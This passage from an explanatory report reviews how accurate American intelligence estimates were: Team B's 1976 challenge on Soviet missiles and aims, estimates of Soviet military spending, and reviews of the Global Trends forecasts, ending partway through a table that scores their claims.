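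The panel also reviewed the agencies' estimates from 1962 to 1975 in an annex. In 1964 the agencies had ruled out a Soviet attempt to match the number of American missiles. As the Soviet force grew, they decided that Soviet leaders wanted equality, and only in the mid-1970s did they seriously consider that the goal might be superiority. A 1966 Air Force dissent came closer to the truth, saying that the Soviet Union was determined to end its inferiority. Team B was right on this point, and the agencies' internal review had found much the same in February.

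But by starting in 1962, the panel left out the missile gap, when analysts who assumed the worst had been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The panel's report did list some later overestimates. In the 1960s the agencies had projected possible large deployments of missile defences and had expected new medium-range missiles too soon. The panel still concluded that the agencies tended "consistently" to underestimate Soviet programmes. That was fair for their 1960s projections of long-range missiles, but not for their whole record.

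### Missile accuracy

Reviewers can test Team B's influence most directly on missile accuracy, the subject of a separate panel. Accuracy mattered because a missile silo can survive a near miss. If Soviet missiles were accurate enough, the Soviet Union might destroy most of America's Minuteman missiles before the United States could fire them.

Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads would land. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R of where it lands. If the warheads scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one destroys the silo is 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²). The table below gives the results for an R of 300 metres, assuming that every warhead works and that two warheads aimed at the same silo do not interfere with each other.

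| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Chance that at least one of two does |
|---|---|---|
| 700 metres | 12% | 22% |
| 400 metres | 32% | 54% |
| 220 metres | 72% | 92% |

Missiles with a CEP of 700 metres would leave most of the silos standing, while missiles with a CEP of 220 metres would destroy nearly all of them. A modest error in estimating accuracy can therefore make a weak threat look overwhelming.

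In the mid-1970s the agencies put the CEP of the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads at about 470 metres. They expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 metres. The accuracy panel challenged this view, and after 1976 the agencies generally used about 400 metres for the first missiles. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions. The agencies apparently took these for the next generation, arriving early, and credited them with CEPs of 220 to 280 metres. In their estimate for 1981, they calculated that two warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo would destroy 75 to 80% of the silos, rising to about 90% by the middle of the decade.

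Podvig found the Soviet figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. The first missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres. Improved versions reached about 350 to 430 metres, and only missiles deployed in 1988 reached 220 metres. The agencies had therefore already overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles before Team B's challenge, and they raised their estimates of it afterwards. Podvig calculated that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely acquired the ability to destroy silos that American analysts thought it had a decade earlier.

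His figures are not exact. Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which he converted into a CEP, and he used a simple model of an attack. But with the official assumptions, the model gives the same results as the official estimates, so the disagreement comes from the accuracy figures rather than his model. The missiles would probably have been even less accurate in an attack, because the Soviet tests covered only about 6,300 kilometres and the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away.

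The Senate committee called the technical panels the most constructive part of the exercise, but it was judging how the two sides worked together and deliberately did not judge which was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, objected that nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He had a good point, but Team B's estimates of missile accuracy fare poorly by that standard.

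The official analysts share the blame, because they had already warned in their 1975 estimate, before the panels met, that Soviet missiles would probably pose a "major threat" to Minuteman in the early 1980s. Even if they had been right about the silos, American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy's value, according to the agencies' 1980 calculation.

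### Bombers, mobile missiles and defences

The objectives panel made its own claims about particular weapons, and the clearest one to check concerns the SS-16, a missile that could travel by truck. The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would keep improving it, and worried that crews could quickly turn the shorter-range SS-20 into an SS-16 by adding a third stage. The official analysts thought Soviet leaders would probably give up the mobile version if they reached a second arms control agreement.

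Each side was partly right. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union did plan in the mid-1970s to deploy about 260 of these missiles by 1985, so the panel was more accurate about Soviet plans. But Soviet officials were dissatisfied with the missile and agreed to eliminate it in the second round of arms talks, as the official analysts had expected.

The two sides also disagreed about the Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. The official analysts thought the Soviet Union intended it mainly for targets in Europe and China. Pipes and his colleagues replied that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air, and that the United States counted its own shorter-range FB-111 as a strategic bomber. The comparison with the FB-111 was odd coming from critics of mirror-imaging, since they were using American practice to infer Soviet plans. They admitted that the Soviet Union had few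 tanker aircraft and that Backfire crews rarely practised refuelling.

The panel added that Soviet factories might produce 500 Backfires by early 1984, too many for targets near the Soviet border alone. But only about 20 were in service in 1976, so the panel was using a production forecast as evidence of what the aircraft were for.

The panel's best statistical point and its worst reasoning both concerned anti-submarine warfare. The agencies had judged that the Soviet Union had little chance of learning within ten years to find American missile submarines in the open ocean. The panel reasonably objected that the agencies knew too little about Soviet research to be so sure. But it also found it "difficult to understand" why such a large research effort had produced no working system, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one that nobody had detected. By that reasoning,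 no observation could count against the threat, because even a failure to find a system would be taken to show that it might be secret.

On missile defence, the panel accepted that existing Soviet systems were weak but saw Soviet research on lasers and particle beams as a sign that the country's leaders expected success. The leaders may well have expected it, but spending on research does not show that a weapon will work.

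The panel's claims about civil defence are harder to judge, because no nuclear war tested them. The panel reported that the Soviet Union aimed to keep deaths below 10 million, and it saw no reason why the Soviets should fail if they kept up their efforts. It put the cost at about a billion dollars a year, or roughly $4 for each Soviet citizen, and noted that some analysts thought this estimate was too low. The shelters alone would not show that the Soviet Union planned to start a nuclear war, since a government might also build them because it feared being attacked.

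### What Soviet leaders wanted

Team B could still have been right about Soviet aims even if every one of these forecasts had been wrong. A government may want missiles that can destroy an enemy's silos but lack the engineers to build them. Soviet leaders' priorities when they could not have everything are more useful evidence of what they wanted.

Podvig finds that Soviet officials gave priority to surviving an attack. In the late 1960s and early 1970s they argued over whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which would have been useful mainly in a first strike, or build ones that could retaliate. They chose to put missiles with several warheads in stronger silos. Engineers tested electronics against nuclear radiation and designed missiles that could launch within about three minutes of an attack on their silo. The Soviet Union also spent heavily on mobile missiles and early-warning systems.

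Between 1978 and 1980, the Soviet Union tested a warhead that could steer itself towards its target, then shelved the project for four years. Podvig argues that a government seeking to destroy American missile silos would have been unlikely to shelve it.

Team B had an answer to part of this. Its members argued that, to Soviet officers, deterring a war and being able to fight one were the same task, and strong silos and command posts help with both. Podvig's evidence therefore weakens the claim that the Soviet Union wanted to strike first more than it weakens the claim that Soviet officers meant to fight as effectively as they could if war came, an intention most armies would share.

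The panel also claimed that Soviet leaders had no notion of "how much is enough". The records contradict this more directly. Soviet plans from the early 1970s called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s, and for staying at that level for the rest of the decade. In 1981 and 1982, American analysts projected about 10,000 warheads by 1988. The panel had also seen no sign that economic difficulty limited Soviet strategic forces, but Podvig finds that the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on how many of the new missiles the Soviet Union deployed.

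He attributes the buildup mainly to the momentum of the Soviet arms industry. For example, the government ordered three different missiles of the same generation, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. Pipes and his colleagues were thus right that the Soviet Union was not merely reacting to American programmes, but probably wrong that it was following a grand design. In 1971 the agencies wrote that Soviet programmes were unlikely to be "the product of a carefully thought out strategy or rationale". The panel quoted this sentence as an example of the agencies' errors, but it now looks like one of their better judgments.

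In the early 1990s, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed senior Soviet officers who had helped to plan for nuclear war. The officers' accounts also strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought the ability to strike first or to fight and win a nuclear war. But the officers had an obvious reason to present their country's plans as defensive, and Podvig himself says that such testimony needs support from documents. Kataev's papers provide some of that support, but they describe missile programmes, so historians have to infer the leaders' beliefs from them.

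In his essay on the Soviet estimates, Raymond Garthoff judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. This is too sweeping, because Team B was right about the missile projections of the 1960s. Anne Cahn's *Killing Détente* (1998) treats the exercise as a political attack by the American right on the CIA. Senator Gary Hart had made a similar charge in 1978, when he called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate bleaker. He said the board's letters showed that some members cared more about changing the estimate's conclusions than about improving its quality.

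Pipes restated his case in a 1977 article, *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*. The following year, Senator Moynihan wrote that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. That showed that Team B or events had persuaded people, but not that Team B was right. Moynihan also proposed a better test, whose argument had best predicted and explained recent events. Team B did well by that test in 1978, after a decade of rapid Soviet building, but much worse once the Soviet Union began replacing its missiles more slowly than almost anyone had projected.

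The most recent defence of Team B, a 2025 introduction to excerpts from its report (*Intelligence Report of Team B*), is narrower. In it, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, credits the panel with identifying mirror-imaging and other habits that the institute says still mislead American analysts. This criticism of analysts' habits has lasted better than the rest of Team B's work, and it does not depend on whether the panel was right about Soviet aims.

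Soviet behaviour does not settle the question either. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 fits the panel's warning that a stronger Soviet Union would take more risks, but a government afraid of losing control of a neighbour might also have invaded. Gorbachev's unilateral cuts in 1988 fit the panel's account badly, although a defender of the panel could reply that he was a different kind of leader from those it studied in 1976.

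### A second team as a check

Team B reviewed more than a decade of estimates, found an assumption that had persisted through several changes of staff, and challenged analysts to defend it. The agencies had not done this well themselves. The Senate committee agreed that the official discussion of Soviet objectives in 1976 was too short to be useful.

But the committee also found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Moynihan replied that the board naturally wanted people who doubted the estimates, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap. That is a good reason to choose critics, but choosing them for their doubts makes their conclusion less informative. Suppose such a panel would report aggressive Soviet aims 95% of the time if the aims were aggressive, and 90% of the time if they were not. An official who had thought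 the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of aggressive aims only from 50% to about 51%. The official might learn much more from the panel's arguments by checking them against the evidence.

The panel's instructions made this problem worse. Its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought, and clever people can make a good case for many false claims. The committee recommended that future panels include a broad range of opinion. Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the best case it could. That would have worked just as well if at least one team had argued that the agencies were overestimating the threat. In 1976 the agencies were two years into a long run of overestimating how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old weapons, and no panel had the job of looking for that mistake.

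## How much did the Soviet Union spend on its military, and is the answer known now?

In 1976, the year of the Team B exercise, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending by more than half, although it had found few additional weapons. The main American estimates now put Soviet military spending in 1980 at 13 to 17% of GNP. Soviet officials later published figures that imply about 8%, and a document of doubtful origin implies more than 20%. Historians have not agreed on a figure, and Soviet leaders may not have had one either.

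### How the CIA worked out the cost

The published Soviet budget was of little use for estimating military spending. In the 1970s and early 1980s it listed defence spending of 17 or 18 billion roubles a year. In 1980 that was 2.8% of GNP, and less than Soviet shoppers spent on sugar and sweets in state stores, according to an article for the Hoover Institution. Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research into the parts of the budget meant for the civilian economy.

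The CIA therefore estimated the cost of the Soviet forces directly. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003), by the economic historian Mark Harrison, describes the method. Analysts estimated how much of everything the Soviet military bought or used in a year, including tanks, missiles, soldiers and fuel. They priced each item in dollars of a fixed year and added up the results. For a total in roubles, they used Soviet prices where they knew them and otherwise multiplied the dollar cost by an estimated ratio of roubles to dollars for that kind of item.

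Suppose a state with a GNP of 12.5 billion roubles buys 1,000 tanks, which would cost $1 million each in America. Analysts think a dollar's worth of tank costs 0.4 roubles, so they put the tanks at 400 million roubles. Everything else the army uses costs 600 million, so the total is 1 billion roubles, a burden of 8% of GNP. Then they learn that each tank costs 1 million roubles. The total rises to 1.6 billion and the burden to 12.8%, but the army still has 1,000 tanks, and their dollar cost is still $1 billion.

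The rouble figure measured the military's burden on the Soviet economy, while the dollar figure helped officials compare Soviet and American forces. Noren cites a study in which Pentagon officials used the CIA's dollar costs to judge whether defending against a nuclear attack was worthwhile. They found that for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attacking forces, the United States would have to spend $3 to protect 70% of its industry.

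But the dollar total could exaggerate Soviet effort, because it priced large numbers of poorly paid conscripts as if they earned the same as American volunteers, which made the Soviet army look very expensive. This distortion is an example of the Gerschenkron effect.

### The revision of 1976

In May 1976 the CIA published new rouble estimates, based on what it called "an unusually large body of new information". Noren gives the estimates from before and after this revision, in 1970 roubles.

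| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion roubles |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP since 1970 | under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90% of the increase came from new information on Soviet prices and costs. For 1975, the midpoint of the new range was 23.5 billion roubles above the old figure, so only about 2.4 billion of that had other causes, such as larger programmes. The CIA did not change its view of the size or strength of Soviet forces, and its estimate of their dollar cost hardly changed.

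The revision meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the analysts had thought, using more of the country's resources to make the same weapons. People could draw opposite conclusions from this, because Soviet leaders were evidently willing to sacrifice more for their forces than the CIA had believed, but those forces also strained the economy more.

Part of the new evidence was a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, which reached the West through intelligence channels. Harrison says this was more than twice the CIA's existing estimate, but Noren puts that estimate at 29 billion, which would make the Soviet figure only about 70% higher. The CIA maintained that its analysts would have raised their estimate anyway as they repriced Soviet weapons. Its harshest critics, the economist Steven Rosefielde and William Lee, a former CIA employee, thought the episode showed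 that the CIA's method was unreliable.

According to the CIA, two separate sources of evidence had led to similar totals. That agreement would not be evidence that the totals were correct if the analysts had adjusted their prices to reach a number they already knew. Outsiders could not check whether they had, because the CIA kept the detailed prices and quantities secret.

The size of the change also damaged trust in the estimates. A senior Pentagon official and a Senate staff member told a panel of outside experts about the growing doubts. Noren regrets that trust fell just as better technical intelligence was greatly improving the CIA's estimates of the forces themselves.

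### The slowdown that analysts noticed late

After 1976 the CIA kept reporting that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. In April 1981 it completed a study, based on more than 40 research projects, which concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support the programmes under way. A year later, another review forecast growth at the usual rate or faster until at least 1985.

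In 1983 the CIA announced that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976, and that total military spending had grown much more slowly than it had reported. If weapons purchases had grown by 4 to 5% a year, they would have been roughly 30% higher by 1982. Noren, who defends most of the CIA's economic work, admits that the agency's analysis of Soviet intentions "missed the boat" in the late 1970s.

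The analysts suggested several causes, including technical delays, shortages of energy and raw materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. A later draft, which the CIA never issued, argued that Soviet planners had most likely built the slowdown into their five-year plan for 1976–80. Noren recalls that senior CIA officials and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new estimates, at a time when President Reagan was rapidly increasing American military spending.

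The Defense Department's own Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used a different method. It started with the published Soviet defense budget, which it treated mainly as the cost of paying and feeding soldiers, and added shares of other budget items to cover weapons, construction and research. For 1980 the DIA estimated spending at 96 to 107 billion roubles in current prices, against the CIA's 94 billion. Totals in current prices can rise even when the military buys no more weapons, so the agencies' different treatment of prices could explain part of any disagreement about growth.

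The CIA's estimates also depended on how it treated price increases. Suppose a factory makes 100 fighter aircraft a year at 2 million roubles each, then replaces them with 100 of a new model at 3 million. Real procurement has grown by 50% if the new aircraft is 50% better, but not at all if the factory has only raised its price. Lee and Rosefielde argued that the CIA attributed too much of such increases to inflation and so missed improvements in quality. Rosefielde concluded that by the 1980s the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military strength.

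If they were right, the CIA's figures would understate real growth somewhat. But the Soviet Union was slow to replace its missiles and bombers, which analysts could count without knowing any prices, and this supports the CIA's finding of a slowdown. That evidence covers only the nuclear forces, so the trend could have been different for tanks and fighters.

### What the Soviet government disclosed

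In the spring of 1989, Soviet and American sources disagreed widely about the share of Soviet output spent on the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3% of GNP in March, while the CIA and DIA reaffirmed their estimate of 15 to 17%. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private American group that warned about Soviet power, put it at 23 to 25%, saying that other estimates left out costs such as pensions and most military research. On 30 May Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would spend 77.3 billion roubles on defence that year, or 8.4% of its GDP, a measure close to GNP.

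The announcement was much more honest than the old budget, but internal papers show that officials considered how the figure would look as well as whether it was accurate. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, a party official responsible for the defence industry, proposed the "artificial formulation" of a figure suitable for publication. It had to include the roughly 20 billion roubles already published and compare acceptably, as a share of GNP, with Western figures. The chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, opposed publication partly because he thought the true figure would be too low for anyone to believe.

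Akhromeev may have meant the prices the military paid, which were low because the state subsidised weapons makers and their suppliers. In 1988 the military bought weapons for 34.2 billion roubles. The economist Dmitri Steinberg, who questioned Soviet statisticians and factory managers in Moscow, added 44.7 billion roubles in subsidies and put the real cost at 78.9 billion. For 1989, the highest total he could reach for defence costs was 133 billion roubles, which Harrison estimated was about 15% of GDP. CIA analysts thought the total might be 130 to 160 billion.

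A measure of what the military cost the Soviet economy should include subsidies, because the steel and labour the military used were not available for anything else. By that measure, the published 8.4% was too low. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges the disclosure "probably better than a half-truth". It was still a poor standard for testing the CIA's estimates, because Soviet officials had chosen the figure partly for how it would look abroad.

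Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that when he came to power in 1985, he found that military spending was 20% of GNP, not 6%. Harrison finds no support for this in the figures released under Gorbachev, and doubts that anyone could have given him a GNP-based figure so early. In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison (2017) goes further, arguing that the government had hidden its military spending so well that nobody knew the total.

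### The Konoplev report

One document, if genuine, would mean that even the DIA's estimates were far too low. In 1991 or 1992 Peter Wiles, an economist who had long studied Soviet military spending, received an unsolicited photocopy of 13 typed pages dated 7 January 1981. They bore the signature of Boris Konoplev, a regional party leader, as chairman of a commission that historians had never heard of. According to the document, the Soviet Union spent 165.6 billion roubles on defence in 1980.

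Harrison published the figures in 2003, after Wiles had died. To compare them with Western accounts, he removed pensions, construction and rent for foreign bases, which left 138.1 billion roubles. That was 22.3% of GNP at official Soviet prices, or 24.6% at factor cost. Germany and Japan had spent about the same share of GNP on their militaries in 1939.

The figures look too regular to be records of actual spending. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion roubles in each of three successive years. Over the five years from 1976, maintaining the forces takes exactly 40% of the total, weapons 25%, and research and construction 10% each. Harrison thought Konoplev's staff might have known the total but received only rough percentages from the defence ministry, and calculated the rest from those.

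Most of the difference between the report and the 1989 figures is in the cost of maintaining the forces, which Konoplev put at 59.1 billion roubles a year and the 1989 budget at 21 billion. His average for weapons, 37 billion, is close to the budget's 35.2 billion. This is unexpected, because weapons were subsidised and most historians would expect hidden spending to show up mainly there. Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet defence industry, suggested that someone might have revalued the spending using American relative prices, which would make soldiers look expensive.

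Harrison gave the document 21 points out of 40 for authenticity, including none for support from other evidence, and compared that score to a coin toss. He could not see who would have gained by forging it, but he suspended judgment. His website now lists the article under *Inactive Papers*, and in his later account of the 1989 disclosure he wrote that the military burden had been close to 15% for years. Unless someone finds the original or a related file, the document is too weak as evidence to overturn the other estimates.

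### Which answer should a reviewer use?

Harrison's comparison for 1980 shows how much depends on the choice. The percentages below all use the same official Soviet GNP figure. Lee subtracted civilian uses from the Soviet machinery industry's output and worked from the remainder.

| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Konoplev report, adjusted by Harrison | 138.1 | 22.3% |
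| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

The CIA's estimate was 92% higher than the later Soviet figure, 16% higher than Steinberg's, and 32% lower than the adjusted Konoplev figure. A reviewer could therefore accuse the agency of either exaggerating the burden or being complacent about it, depending on which figure they used for comparison.

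Firth and Noren (1998) defended the CIA's method in *Soviet defense spending*. Both were former CIA analysts, and the CIA's history centre sponsored their book, so they were hardly neutral. But the higher American estimates do little to discredit the CIA's total for 1980. Lee's range includes it, and the DIA's low figure is only 2 billion roubles above it. The critics disagreed with the CIA much more about how fast Soviet military strength was growing and whether the agency had been honest about its revisions.

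The close agreement on 13 to 17% is useful evidence, but the rival estimates also had weaknesses. Rosefielde, who put the burden at 16.5% for 1977, started from the CIA's counts of weapons, so his figure was not an independent check. Lee relied more on published Soviet statistics but subtracted one large number from another, so a small error in either could cause a large error in his result. Steinberg also used Soviet accounts but assumed that they left out most defence production, which nobody has confirmed.

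Even with a complete archive, a reviewer would have to decide which costs to count before judging whether the CIA was right. Steinberg put Soviet military spending in 1987 and 1988 at 20 to 21% of GNP when he included costs such as foreign aid and preparations for wartime production, which many countries do not count as defence. The reviewer would also have to decide whether to value weapons at the subsidised price or at what they cost to make.

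## What have reviews of the Global Trends reports found?

The National Intelligence Council published seven *Global Trends* reports between 1997 and 2021. Reviewers have found that the reports often correctly identified the direction of large, slow changes, but underestimated their speed and relied too much on the assumptions of the day. Reviewers can easily look up how fast the world economy grew or when Saddam Hussein lost power, whereas economists still disagree about what the Soviet Union spent on its military. But it is often hard to tell what the *Global Trends* reports had forecast. Nobody appears to have scored every claim in even one edition, and much of the later reports consists of scenarios that cannot be scored.

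### From forecasts to scenarios

Each report looked ahead to a particular year.

| Target year | Published | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1997 | 13 |
| 2015 | 2000 | 15 |
| 2020 | 2005 | 15 |
| 2025 | 2008 | 17 |
| 2030 | 2012 | 18 |
| 2035 | 2017 | 18 |
| 2040 | 2021 | 19 |

The council timed the reports for a new or returning president and released them to the public, so reviewers can read them without the deletions that hamper work on the old Soviet estimates. The council used open sources and consulted widely outside the government. For the 2030 edition it drew on experts in nearly 20 countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shaping the world of 2030*. It also used International Futures, a computer model from the University of Denver. The Pardee Center's *Global Trends 2030* quotes the council as saying that the model provided "an overall framework" for subjects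 from geopolitics to health.

The first edition made some very direct forecasts, including that "the next 15 years will witness the transformation of North Korea" and that military tension on the peninsula would end. The council later moved away from this style. Mathew Burrows, the principal author of the editions for 2020, 2025 and 2030, explains why in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports* (2021). He writes that in the mid-1990s it had seemed enough to describe trends in a world where American leadership was assured. A decade later, the authors had decided that change was more typical than continuity and that scenarios should be "the core of the report".

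A scenario is a story about one way the future could go. The 2030 edition has four, called "alternative worlds", and the 2040 edition has five. According to the introduction reprinted in Ethical Markets' *Global Trends 2030 report from the U.S. National Intelligence Council*, the 2030 edition also separates "megatrends", judged likely under any scenario, from "game-changers", whose course was much less certain. A reviewer can check the megatrends as ordinary forecasts, but can't check the four worlds the same way.

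### Why a set of scenarios can hardly be wrong

Suppose analysts writing about 2040 consider whether the world economy will grow quickly or slowly and whether the great powers will cooperate or quarrel. Combining the answers gives four scenarios, and whatever happens will look more or less like one of them. If the result falls in between, the analysts can say that it mixes two. The council explicitly allowed for such mixing in the 2030 edition, writing that "the future will probably consist of elements from all the scenarios" (quoted in Defense Media Network's *Global Trends 2030*). It is hard to imagine an outcome in 2030 that would contradict this statement.

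Attaching probabilities to the scenarios would change that, as it would have for the alternative Soviet forces that the agencies began to describe in 1970. If one group of authors thinks a world of slow growth and quarrelling powers is 60% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely, but neither publishes its numbers, both will present the same four scenarios and can later say they foresaw what happened. An official who read the report would also not know which scenario to prepare for most urgently.

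Scenarios also contain a lot of detail, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on five independent events, each with a 70% chance, all five will happen only about 17% of the time. In practice, nobody requires every detail to come true, and an author looking back can choose whichever one did. Burrows calls a scenario in the 2020 edition about a new caliphate a "home run", because the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) proclaimed one years later. He adds that other scenarios "were not as prescient", without naming them or saying how many there were.

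A set of scenarios can still fail by leaving out something important. Burrows makes this complaint about the 2040 edition, whose five scenarios run through the possible relations between China and the West "in an almost mechanical way". He would have liked one about whether artificial intelligence will give people more or less power over their lives. This kind of criticism can show that the authors imagined too narrow a range of futures, but not that they misjudged how likely any of them was, because they never gave likelihoods.

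### What the reviewers criticised

The National Intelligence Council itself commissioned the most thorough early review. Before starting on the 2030 edition, it asked academics to read the four earlier reports together and look for strengths and lasting blind spots, then held a conference on the results. The council summarised the academics' recommendations in the 2030 edition. They wanted more on the role of the United States, whose central position earlier reports had taken for granted, and a clearer account of how states and other powerful groups affect one another. They also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks, ideology, and the indirect consequences of events.

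The academics' remaining criticism, about speed, comes closest to a finding on accuracy. They thought the reports had the directions right, with China rising and Russia declining, but that China had consistently gained power faster than forecast. Taken together, the four reports seemed to underestimate how quickly things change. Someone who reads only one edition could easily miss this, just as CIA analysts could miss a trend in their missile projections by comparing each one only with the previous year's.

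In September 2012 *Foreign Policy* published *Trending Upward*, a critique by two outside scholars. Michael Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleague Philip Tetlock was a psychologist who had spent two decades testing experts' forecasts. They worked from examples rather than a count. In an extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they note that the reports' predictions ranged from the very specific, such as Saddam Hussein losing power by 2010, to the much more general. Their main proposal, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), was that the council should try to give possible futures "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities".

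Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that December that the most common fault he saw was a tendency to treat the conventional wisdom of the moment as a blueprint for the next 15 or 20 years. *Global Trends 2015*, written at the end of the 1990s boom, forecast that the world economy would "return to the high levels of growth reached in the 1960s and early 1970s". Horowitz was sympathetic, since current developments usually have causes that will last for a while. In *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies reports the same habit in its own work. The first pattern of mistakes it lists is overestimating current issues and extending them into the future.

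This criticism differs a little from the academics' point about speed, and the two can conflict. Forecasters who extend a trend too far will overestimate change if the trend stops, as the reports did with economic growth, while those who assume that a trend will weaken will underestimate change if it continues, as the reports apparently did with China. Advice to "expect more change" would have helped with China, but it would not have shown which way world growth would turn.

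NightWatch, a newsletter on security affairs, was much harsher. It reviewed the first edition on 20 December 2012, and the website Townhall republished the review as *A Look at Government Predictions from 1997*. The reviewer found it "hard to imagine a trends assessment that could be so wrong". In his account, the report tacitly assumed that the world economy would keep growing, so the 2008 financial crisis ruined almost every prediction. He also thought the report wrongly predicted the decline of the nation-state.

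The point about the hidden assumption is a good one, because readers cannot question an assumption that the authors never state. But the newsletter did not list or count the predictions. It mentioned "a handful of accurate extrapolations" and said there was little point in going through the rest. The reviewer also complained that he struggled to understand many of the judgments, especially those about nations' changing "agendas", a word the authors never defined. A fair score would have put many of these sentences in a separate group, because a sentence too vague to understand cannot be judged wrong. The report would then have looked less inaccurate, but also less useful.

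Readers even disagree about how the early editions portrayed the United States. NightWatch found that the first edition emphasized American decline and that every later one returned to it. The council's academic reviewers read the same four reports and thought they assumed American centrality. Burrows sides with the academics, recalling that "relative decline" was a taboo subject until he and his colleagues "snuck" it into the 2025 edition. A country can be central and declining at once, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, nobody can settle whether a forecast of decline was right while careful readers cannot agree that the report made one.

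Critics also fault the reports for not mentioning some events. The Washington Times noted that the 1997 edition missed both the financial crisis of 2008 and the Asian crisis that began the year it came out. The newspaper's strongest example was Global Trends 2015, published months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. By its summary, the report said that terrorists would keep attacking American military and diplomatic sites abroad, but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a possible terrorist attack on American soil. The claim about American soil is slightly unfair, because the report warned that computer attacks could reach the United States "within its traditional continental sanctuary" and named terrorists among the possible attackers, although it was uncertain how soon they would acquire the skills.

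Omissions are hard to score because a report could have mentioned an unlimited number of things. A reviewer who lists the great surprises of a period will find that any forecaster missed most of them, because a surprise is an event that few people expected. The European institute left such events out of its own review and examined only developments that it had expected and that failed to happen. Those errors can be counted, but this method does not penalize a forecaster for saying nothing about terrorism. A reviewer could avoid both problems by listing subjects such as war between major powers, financial crises and epidemics before reading the report, and then checking what it said about each.

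Near the end of 2014, the news site Defense One published Kedar Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, which set long passages from the 2015 edition, arranged by subject, beside short accounts of what had happened since. Pavgi credited the report with predicting that China would use imported weapons technology to strengthen its navy and air force, and that information technology would help terrorists form loose international networks. The report had also said that Iraq could, under some scenarios, test a missile able to reach the United States before 2015, and that it could develop a nuclear weapon. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States found no active programme for weapons of mass destruction.

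Pavgi's long quotations show how often the report used "could" or "may". Iraq never tested such a missile, but the report had said only that a test was possible, so its statement was not exactly false. The report also said that some states "may decrease or even cease" their support for terrorists and that weak states "could drift" towards supporting them, so either a rise or a fall in state support would have fitted.

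The most recent scholarly review is *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), by James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School and Roger George, who was a CIA analyst for 30 years and also served as a National Intelligence Officer. Wirtz and George examined the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025* and reported several analytical biases, as well as a critical factor that American long-range estimates do not consider adequately. They also observed that scholars and intelligence officers had spent relatively little time studying why some such estimates succeed and others fail.

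### Eight claims compared with events

A check of the eight claims below shows how a claim's wording affects whether it is judged right. Critics, journalists or former authors had already picked out six of them. The other two, on world population and the size of China's economy, cover subjects that reviewers tend to neglect. The sample is therefore not random and cannot show what share of all the claims in the reports were right. A claim counts as right here if its wording fits the outcome and some plausible outcome would have contradicted it.

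| Edition | Claim | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Saddam Hussein will no longer rule Iraq by 2010 | An American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003 | Right |
| 2010 | "Elimination of military tensions" in Korea within 15 years | North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009 and shelled a South Korean island in 2010 | Wrong |
| 2015 | World population of 7.2 billion in 2015 | About 7.4 billion, by United Nations estimates | Right, slightly low |
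| 2015 | World growth returns to "the high levels" of the 1960s and early 1970s | About 3% a year in 2001–15, against about 5% in the 1960s, on World Bank figures | Wrong |
| 2015 | China has "tens to several tens" of nuclear missiles aimed at the United States | The Pentagon's 2015 report to Congress counted 50 to 60 Chinese intercontinental missiles | Right on the number |
| 2020 | A scenario in which a new caliphate emerges | The Islamic State proclaimed one in 2014 | Too vague |
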